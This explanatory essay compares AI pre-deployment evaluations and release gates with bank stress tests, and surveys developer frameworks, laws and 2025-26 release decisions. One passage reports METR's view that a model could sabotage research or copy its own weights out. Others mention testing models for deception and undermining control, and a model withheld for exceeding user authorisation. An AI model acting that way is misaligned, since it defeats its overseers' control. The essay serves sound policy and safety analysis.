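# Pre-deployment evaluations as conditions for releasing AI models, compared with bank stress tests

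## How a release gate and a bank stress test work

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside body runs on an AI model before users get access to it. Testers check whether the model can do something dangerous, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards would stop a user who wanted that help. A release gate is a rule or practice under which the developer releases the model, or releases it more widely, only if the results meet a stated condition. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published policies that connect test results to decisions about development or release, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of common practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

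Bank supervisors have run a comparable exercise, the stress test, since 2009. The supervisor estimates how much capital each large bank would have left at its lowest point in a hypothetical severe recession. Both exercises are used to forecast harm before a developer widens access to a model or a bank pays money out to shareholders. The parallel is inexact, because a developer often tests its own model whereas the supervisor makes the final calculations for a bank, and because a release gate usually ends in a judgement rather than a number.

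### From a feared harm to a decision on release

The developer first chooses which harms to test for, and any others go untested. The usual choices are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it. In a process called threat modelling, the developer and specialists then work out who might cause each harm, by what route, and where on that route most people get stuck.

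A capability threshold comes next. It is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or no release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these thresholds are described in words. A typical one is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to create and deploy one of the weapons just listed. How much help counts as "significant" has to be decided later, since the threshold doesn't give a quantity.

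The tasks are meant to show whether the model crosses the threshold. The quickest are benchmarks, standard question sets that a computer can mark. If a new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe to release, the developer infers that the new one is no more dangerous. Other tasks test a specific bottleneck. If experts believe that amateurs fail at laboratory work, the testers check whether the model can help an amateur complete a laboratory protocol. The most demanding tasks simulate a large part of the threat from end to end. Some novices attempt the main steps with the model and others without it, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds.

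A poor score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability unless the testers have tried hard to get a good one. This effort, called elicitation, uses prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training to get the model to show its full ability. A model that refuses to answer a question scores the same as one that does not know the answer, so testers who do not separate the two will mistake refusals for ignorance.

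Scoring leaves room for interpretation, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10 of 50 novices finish the simulated steps without the model and 18 of 50 finish them with it. The success rate is 16 percentage points higher with the model (36% rather than 20%), but with groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 33 points. The result is compatible with the model giving no help and with it enabling an additional one in three novices to finish. A developer that wants to release the model can read this as "no significant effect", while a worried outsider can read it as a warning. A larger trial would narrow the interval, but it would cost more and add weeks before launch.

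If the model reaches the threshold, the next step is a safeguard evaluation, in which testers play the attacker and check whether refusals, filters and monitoring prevent harmful use of the model's capabilities. Some policies list the protections a developer must have in place once a model reaches the threshold, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains with the protections on. Someone then decides whether to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends clear accountability for that decision and some separation between the people who assess a model and the people who build it.

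### Three findings that all count as passing

A developer can report that a model passed when the testers have found any of three rather different things.

A rule-out is a finding that the model is below the threshold. It is the strongest favourable result because it concerns the model itself. If the remaining bottlenecks would stop an amateur even when everyone had a copy of the model, filters and user checks hardly matter for that harm.

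The model may instead be above the threshold, with safeguards that the developer judges sufficient. The favourable finding then applies only to the model combined with its refusals, filters and monitoring. It no longer holds if a thief copies the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) and runs them without the filters, or if users learn to write prompts that get around the refusals.

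The developer may also clear the model only for selected users, such as a few dozen security firms that it has vetted. This is the first step of a staged release, in which more users get access later. The developer may have chosen it because the safeguards are not yet good enough for the public. The model has then passed for the vetted firms but, for now, failed for everyone else. Anyone studying whether passing leads to wider release has to count these clearances separately, or a restriction on release will be counted as a success.

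According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can show that a new model is acceptable by comparing it with an older one. The new model can be weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards, or about as strong as one that specific safeguards have made safe, provided it will get similar safeguards. This saves work and is often sensible, but the new verdict depends on the old one, so a mistake about the earlier model carries over to later models with no new test to catch it.

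### The same steps in a bank

Bank stress tests are meant to keep large banks from running out of capital in a deep recession, which could make them fail or stop lending and so worsen the recession. Capital is the funding that comes from a bank's owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. The threshold is a capital ratio, which is the bank's capital divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The US minimum is 4.5% for common equity tier 1, the highest-quality capital.

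A bank stress test uses an adverse scenario instead of tasks. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Judge explains that the regulator typically supplies the scenario, the bank supplies data about its loans and other business, and the regulator uses its own model to calculate how the bank would fare. Banks also run tests with their internal tools, from which the supervisor learns something about the quality of their risk management. Elicitation has no close counterpart, because the supervisor calculates the bank's performance instead of observing it. Errors can enter through the bank's records, the scenario or the regulator's model. There is also no separate test of safeguards, because capital is the safeguard and the stress test measures it directly.

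Take a bank with risk-weighted assets of $1,000bn and capital of $120bn, which makes a capital ratio of 12%. Under the scenario it loses $70bn on bad loans and investments. It goes on earning as well, and takes in $30bn of revenue after costs. Ignoring tax, and keeping the risk-weighted assets fixed, the bank ends with

120 − 70 + 30 = $80bn,

or 8% of its risk-weighted assets. That is 3.5 percentage points above the minimum, and the bank passes.

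The Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 large banks against a scenario in which unemployment climbs to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. It projected that the banks would lose nearly $708bn and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, with every bank staying above the minimum.

### How the fall becomes a limit on dividends

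If that were all, the American test would sort banks into those above 4.5% and those below, and in 2026 it would have sorted every one of them into the same box. But supervisors also use the size of the fall. In 2020 the Federal Reserve (2020) replaced a fixed buffer of 2.5%, which every large bank had to hold on top of its minimum, with a stress capital buffer that depends on the bank's own test result. The formula, as the Federal Reserve's *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement* gives it in words, comes to this:

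buffer = (starting ratio − lowest ratio under stress) + (four quarters of planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets), with a floor of 2.5%.

Suppose the example bank plans to pay $5bn in dividends over the year, which is 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Adding this to the 4-point fall in its ratio gives a buffer of 4.5%. With the 4.5% minimum, the total requirement is 9%, or $90bn. The bank has $120bn, which is $30bn more than required. In the table, everything about the bank stays fixed except the losses that the supervisor projects.

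| Projected losses | Lowest ratio under stress | Buffer | Total requirement | Capital the bank must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50bn | 10% | 2.5% | 7% | $70bn |
| $70bn | 8% | 4.5% | 9% | $90bn |
| $90bn | 6% | 6.5% | 11% | $110bn |
| $110bn | 4% | 8.5% | 13% | $130bn |

With losses of $50bn, $70bn or $90bn, the bank stays above the 4.5% minimum, but the capital it must hold varies by as much as $40bn. With losses of $110bn, it falls below the minimum under stress, and its requirement exceeds the $120bn it has. The formula still contains the old pass mark. Where the floor does not bind, a bank meets its requirement on the day of the test if and only if its stressed ratio, after subtracting planned dividends, is at least 4.5%.

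A bank that falls short keeps its licence but faces limits on distributions to shareholders and discretionary bonuses, which tighten as the shortfall grows. The limits are in the eCFR's *Capital conservation buffer, countercyclical capital buffer amount, and GSIB surcharge*, the online text of the federal rule as it stood in August 2026. A bank that holds more than its full buffer faces no cap. If it holds between 75% and 100% of the buffer, its payouts may total no more than 60% of its eligible retained income, a measure of profit over the previous four quarters. The cap drops to 40% of that income if the bank holds between 50% and 75% of the buffer, 20% if it holds between 25% and 50%, and zero if it holds 25% or less. The example bank, with its requirement of 9%, would face the 60% cap at an actual ratio of 8%, the 40% cap at 7% and the 20% cap at 6%, and could make no payouts at 5.5%.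 The Federal Reserve's Board can grant exceptions on request.

The very largest banks also have a surcharge. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists JPMorgan Chase with a buffer of 2.5% and a surcharge of 4.5%, for a total of 11.5%. DB USA, Deutsche Bank's American arm, has no surcharge but a buffer of 11.5%, for a total of 16%. Of the 33 banks on the list, 14 are at the 2.5% floor, two of them only because no stress test has yet set their buffer. Because the buffer can't go below that floor, a bank whose projected fall shrinks from 2 points to 1 doesn't get a smaller buffer.

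The buffers in force in December 2026 are based on the 2025 test or, for banks not tested that year, the 2024 test. The 2026 test did not change them because the Federal Reserve (2026) voted in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comment. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Board approved two further rules on 30 September by six votes to one. Under one, the public can comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. The other averages a bank's two latest results, starting in 2028, so that a fall of 2 points one year and 4 the next would count as 3. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut year-to-year swings in requirements by about half. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against, said they would significantly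 weaken the test, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*.

No AI developer's release gate uses a formula like this one. A developer can release a model in stages, from ten users to a thousand to everyone, but no rule sets how many users a given score allows.

### Who pays when the test is wrong

A false pass is a favourable result for a model or bank that should have failed, and a false fail is an unfavourable result for one that should have passed.

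The example bank shows what a false pass can cost. Suppose the supervisor projects losses of $70bn in a recession that would actually cause losses of $110bn. The bank's requirement is $90bn, so over time it can pay $30bn of its $120bn in capital to shareholders without using its buffer. If the recession then arrives, the bank starts with $90bn, loses $110bn, earns $30bn and has $10bn left, a ratio of 1%. The shareholders lose most of what they still had in the bank but keep the $30bn. The risk of the remaining shortfall falls on creditors, on borrowers who can no longer get loans and perhaps on taxpayers. In explaining why buffers exist, the Federal Reserve notes that some firms kept paying dividends and discretionary bonuses during the crisis of 2007 to 2009 while their finances deteriorated.

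A false fail, or a buffer that is too large, costs the bank's shareholders first. If the true losses would be $50bn and the supervisor projects $70bn, the bank must hold $20bn more capital than it needs. Households and businesses may bear some of the cost, because banks that must hold more capital may lend less or charge more.

With a release gate, the harm from a wrong result is shared more unevenly. When a dangerous model passes, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as the victims of an attack that the model made easier. The developer may face lawsuits or damage to its reputation, but it does not bear the full loss. When a harmless model fails, the developer loses revenue and perhaps its lead over rivals, and would-be users go without something useful. The developer, which runs the test, is therefore hurt immediately by a false fail but bears only part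 of the harm from a false pass. This is a reason to expect pressure towards lenient results, though it does not prove that any particular developer has given in to it.

Supervisors have their own reason to avoid bad news, because announcing that a large bank is weak can start a run on it. Judge argues that regulators hesitate to hold a public test unless they have the means to contain the damage. She attributes the rigour of the first American test, in 2009, partly to its backstop of public money for banks that could not raise enough capital from investors.

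### Harm before release

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disputed in January 2025 that release is the right point for a gate. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. It concedes that pre-deployment testing suits cars, toys and medical devices, because those products mainly endanger the people who use them.

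METR describes three ways a model could lead to harm before its release. Someone may steal the weights, in which case it doesn't matter that the developer never released the model. Employees may secretly misuse the model for ideological or practical ends. Or the model itself may pursue unintended goals and, as an agent inside the company, sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers. METR thinks this could happen even during training. A test that comes after months of internal use doesn't prevent any of these.

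A developer can withdraw a model from public access, which ends outsiders' misuse of it through that access, and can also halt internal use. But once the weights exist, someone can steal them, and stopping the training run does not remove that risk.

METR describes where harm could arise but does not estimate how likely each route is. A reader who thinks misuse by the public is by far the largest danger could accept every step of the argument and still want most of the effort at the point of release. METR says pre-deployment testing is likely necessary but not sufficient alone, and does not want developers to stop doing it. It asks them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, forecast what the next model will be able to do, secure the weights before building anything stronger, monitor internal use, and tell the public how they make these decisions.

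Bank supervisors do not face this problem in the same form, because a stress test is not tied to a release. The supervisor tests a bank that is already lending, and tests it again a year later, or two years later for the smaller banks in the programme. Testing a model repeatedly during development would be closer to that pattern, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning, the further training that makes a raw model usable. A developer that tests early enough to prevent internal harm may therefore be testing a model before its eventual capabilities can be measured.

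## What the written rules require after a pass or a fail

What a developer must do with a test result depends on its own policy and on the law wherever it offers the model. Nearly all rules in force in 2026 let the developer decide whether to release a model. The European Commission can demand the withdrawal of a model already on the market, but it does not approve models beforehand. A fail may oblige the developer to add safeguards or wait, while a pass permits release without requiring it.

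### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI sets the thresholds and arranges the tests. It can deploy a model that reaches High only once it judges its own safeguards sufficient, and a model that reaches Critical also needs sufficient safeguards during development. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

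OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes the Critical level for cyberattacks. At that level, a suitably equipped model can find new security flaws in "many well-protected systems" (OpenAI decides what counts as many) and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.

The framework also says that OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the worst in the field, but it requires little if the other developer's safeguards are very weak.

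Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. By 18 November it had added safety reviews before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated computing environments, practical use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This partly answers METR's objection that a model can do harm before release, because a model now needs a safety review before employees can put it to practical use.

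OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation during training, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration, and in September it was still writing the framework for putting it into practice.

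The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works similarly. The company defines "critical capability levels" and runs early-warning tests for them. When a model reaches a level, staff write a safety case, and one of Google's own governance bodies must find the case adequate before the model becomes generally available. Here too, whether the company follows the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

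### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

Anthropic made a firmer promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the policy paired levels of capability with protections called AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which drops that commitment. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

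Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, still gives a collective action problem as the main reason. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

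Anthropic also says that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that a fixed list can miss some of the biggest risks while requirements that turn out to matter very little take up 95% of the compliance work. He says that Anthropic has seen this several times with its own policy.

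Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic acknowledged a related problem in its log of changes. It had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automating AI research, but it wrote that confidently ruling out that the model had reached the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". A promise to stop at a threshold is hard to apply when nobody can tell whether a model has reached it, though someone who favours caution could argue that this doubt is a good reason to stop.

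A stronger objection to the argument from competition is that it removes the pledge to pause when the pledge would have mattered most. A developer with no close rivals loses little by pausing, so a pledge is needed when rivals are catching up, and Anthropic now declines to be bound in that situation. In Anthropic's defence, the old pledge was weaker than it sounded, because the company could always rewrite its policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. But Anthropic would have had to amend that policy publicly to go ahead without the required protections, whereas now it can go ahead and explain its decision in a report.

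### What replaced it

Anthropic made some narrower promises that depend on its competitors. One applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a model that can automate AI research, and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed. It also aims to follow its own recommendations for the industry where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions are met.

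The condition about being in the lead looks hard to meet. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report of November 2026, gives Amodei's own view that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With rivals that close, "clear evidence" that none of them will soon catch up would be unusual. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the personal newsletter Tech Trenches, made a similar complaint about Anthropic's June pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. It argued that such a pledge never takes effect because one of the rivals will always refuse.

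Anthropic said in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. In version 3.4 it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the listed conditions, but neither statement obliges it to do anything.

The thresholds survive, mostly as points at which Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make a strong case for safety. The one for automated AI research is unusually exact. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. Dramatic means twice the normal rate, in a particular sense. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. Together these are worth a factor of

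3 × 3 = 9.

Doubling the rate of progress fits two years of ninefold gains into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), whereas doubling the year's gain would give 18-fold. The comparison is with both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much to the research.

Someone still has to judge whether automation caused the speed-up. In November, according to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI. This estimate is close to the wording of the threshold but covers a narrower set of abilities and uses a different baseline. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times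 report, says Anthropic activated part of its policy that month.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it estimates the danger that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. These reports do not coincide with releases, and Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research. Employees could therefore be using such a model for weeks before outsiders read about the risks.

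Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that the model adds relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose (its "marginal risk"), the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves.

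Outside reviewers are involved late and have no veto. Anthropic must use an outside reviewer if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may appear 37 days after the board received the report. By then, the chief executive has already approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's.

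Its rules on independence exclude organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic and individual reviewers with a financial interest or close personal ties. They also advise against teams whose revenue and reputation depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. The word "entirely" would allow a reviewer that earns most of its income from AI developers.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and may proceed only if the model meets them. Otherwise the signatory must strengthen its safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then reassess the risk.

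The Code requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Evaluators must have adequate access, which can include versions of the model with few safeguards, and adequate time, which the Code puts at 20 business days or more as a guide. The evaluators report their findings, but the signatory still decides whether to release the model.

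Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties in the Act. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so a dangerous one could be in use while officials investigate. If the developer has published the weights, a recall will not retrieve the copies that others have downloaded.

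### State laws, the executive order and the accord

California's SB 53, the first American state law aimed at frontier AI, lets companies choose their own methods. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it can't refuse a release. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that companies design the practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the expertise, and that government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits. Amodei classes all three as transparency laws.

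Requiring a company to follow its own framework gives the framework legal force, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little. Anthropic's main policy acknowledges that the company meets SB 53 with a separate compliance document. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as proof that a developer will write one submission for the law and another "for real" if it needs to. The separation also has an innocent explanation, since Anthropic says it wants to keep its main policy focused on the most severe dangers. Either way, the state can hold Anthropic to the compliance document.

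The federal process under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, is voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works. National security agencies build a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. If a model reaches the classified threshold, the government designates it a "covered frontier model" and asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the first "trusted partners" get it. These partners are firms that receive new models early, such as critical infrastructure operators. The order gives no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for choosing partners. In September, CBS News reported that the government had not published the testing framework.

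The Federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as assessors, because they do not depend on developers for money, and that the agencies keep the final decision. The Federal Reserve also sets and applies the standard in its stress tests, but the public can comment on its scenarios and on changes to its models, which nobody outside the government can do with a classified benchmark.

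The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. It covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the accord advocates steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Under the accord, an auditor who finds a serious problem can report it but cannot stop a release.

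### Proposals for a government veto

OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for federal rules in 2026 but disagreed about what should follow a fail. Under OpenAI's legislative proposal, an outside evaluator would assess a model but could not block its release. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* says the company emphasizes international standards, which would define what counts as good evidence and how rigorous safeguards must be. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, also proposed flexible limits on how far an AI system may surpass human intelligence.

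Amodei's June essay bases its proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government licenses and inspects. If the tests showed unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter deployment. Amodei had previously supported only disclosure, because he thought nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take and a premature law might require useless work. By June he thought the dangers were clear enough to justify binding rules.

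Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes earlier checks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that companies would have to assess risk before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and that regulators could block either step as well as commercial release. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait for its own new models. Amodei doesn't want the federal law to stop states from going further or to protect compliant companies from lawsuits.

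WPXI reports that under the last of his five principles, the law would stop developers from training or deploying a model past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Anthropic withdrew a nearly identical rule from its policy in February. Withdrawing the rule and proposing the law are consistent if the collective action argument is right, because a law would make competitors wait as well. Anthropic's case for dropping the pledge is therefore only as strong as the prospects of such a law, and until one passes, no developer has to stop training or deploying models at those thresholds.

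### Objections to the veto

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the plan makes the regulator a single point of failure. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays his view that Amodei writes at length about how to make AI systems trustworthy but does not ask how to do the same for the officials who could shut them down. An official who can refuse a release can also punish a company that is out of favour, or approve a model in exchange for something unrelated.

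Amodei had partly anticipated this in June, when he asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions and limited the power to four kinds of risk. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile opinion piece, notes that the November version requires a defined administrative process for using the power. How much protection that process gives depends on details such as deadlines, written reasons and appeals to a court. Bank supervision leaves less room for favouritism at this point, because a published formula sets the caps on a bank's payouts, whereas deciding what counts as "unacceptable risk" takes judgement each time.

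Le Pogam also says that rules only companies with large legal teams can afford to follow would let incumbents write them and shut out newcomers. The size of this effect depends on how much compliance costs rise with a developer's spending. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing and paperwork cost $20m per model. That is 1% of the budget for a company spending $2bn on a model and 10% for a challenger spending $200m. Amodei's computing-power threshold would exempt small developers, but a challenger has to cross it to compete at the frontier, and would start paying the full cost just as it became a threat to the leaders.

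Hot Air suspects that the evaluators would come from a circle of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic and its founders. This complaint would be weaker if government agencies did the testing, as the proposal allows, but it would apply again to licensed private testers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions the industry's right to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slower pace. His objection applies more to voluntary schemes than to a law. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up one such scheme, a standards body, by early 2027.

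Other critics find the proposal too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Thezvi supports mandatory tests and audits but doubts that they will constrain companies. The large developers already test their models, and a company acting in bad faith could write a risk report that meets only the law's literal requirements.

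### Who can refuse a release

| Rule or proposal | Who can refuse a release | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Company policy |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | A Google governance body | Company policy |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | Company policy |
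| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer before release; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model on the market | Law, with a voluntary code |
| California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | Law |
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer | Voluntary for developers |
| White House accord | The developer | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's legislative proposal | The developer | Proposal |
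| Amodei's June proposal | The government, after third-party testing | Proposal |
| Amodei's November proposal | The government, which could also block training and internal use | Proposal |

The table shows who has the authority to say no, but not how often they use it. A company whose policy never forces it to stop may still stop by choice, though outsiders have trouble checking whether it has. Tech Trenches notes that when Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, nobody outside the company had seen the original start date. The best independent support came from the company's share prospectus, which had mentioned a delay of more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the author believes that Anthropic did postpone something.

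Some of Anthropic's rules make its conduct easier to check. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Reports, staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound. Embedded evaluators could see more, but thezvi says companies have so far given them less than an employee's full access, partly to protect intellectual property.

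Developers can also change a rule before anyone finds that they have broken it. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, and it is allowed to publish a new version on the day that version takes effect. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit in its policy. It said the extra time had improved the tests, and it extended the limit to six months in the new version.

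## What developers did after their evaluations, 2025 to 2026

Between May 2025 and November 2026, AI developers repeatedly found that a new model had reached a capability threshold, or that they could no longer show it hadn't. They usually added safeguards and released the model, as their policies allow. In the clearest cases where they held a model back, they did so because a safeguard or the model's behavior was inadequate.

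| Model | Date | Finding | Safeguards | Access and later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out significant help with weapons of mass destruction | Filters on weapons-related requests; tighter security for the weights | Paying users |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | OpenAI treated it as High for biological and chemical weapons, as a precaution | Refusals and monitoring for biological risks | Paying users |
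| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | OpenAI treated it as High for cyberattacks, as a precaution | Monitoring; vetting for advanced security work | Paying users |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | It uncovered thousands of software vulnerabilities | Access for chosen organisations only | Selected companies at first; about 200 organisations by June |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Testers found no broad way round its safeguards | Filters on cybersecurity and other high-risk subjects | The public; withdrawn on 12 June; back on 1 July with a new filter |
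| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Same underlying model as Fable 5 | Fewer filters, so access for chosen organisations only | Withdrawn on 12 June; approved US organisations from 26 June |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Critical for cyberattacks | Refusal of advanced cyber requests; full abilities for a few testers | Selected organisations, then paying users |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | It did not keep well enough to what users had authorised | None announced | Not released |
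| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | – | Restricted access at first | More Gemini 4 models followed from mid-October |
| New Anthropic models, unnamed | 30 November 2026 | Filters against misuse were below Anthropic's standard | Better filters in preparation | General release paused |

### Doubt treated as a fail

Anthropic explained its decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, an announcement of May 2025. It had not established that the model could significantly help people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it could not rule this out, although it had done so for earlier models. It therefore applied the protections its policy required for models with this capability and released the model the same day.

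OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and other software for its user. In the system card, a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI classed the agent as High for biological and chemical weapons as a precaution, without definite evidence that a novice could use it to cause severe harm. In February 2026, the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks, also as a precaution, according to its system card.

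In each case the developer went without a rule-out, the strongest favourable result, and still launched the model. Treating doubt as a fail is cautious, but it is also fairly easy when the required safeguards are ready, because the developer pays for the filters and annoys some customers but keeps its launch date. The three launches are evidence that a test result can change the safeguards on a model. They don't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI would have waited if the safeguards had not been ready.

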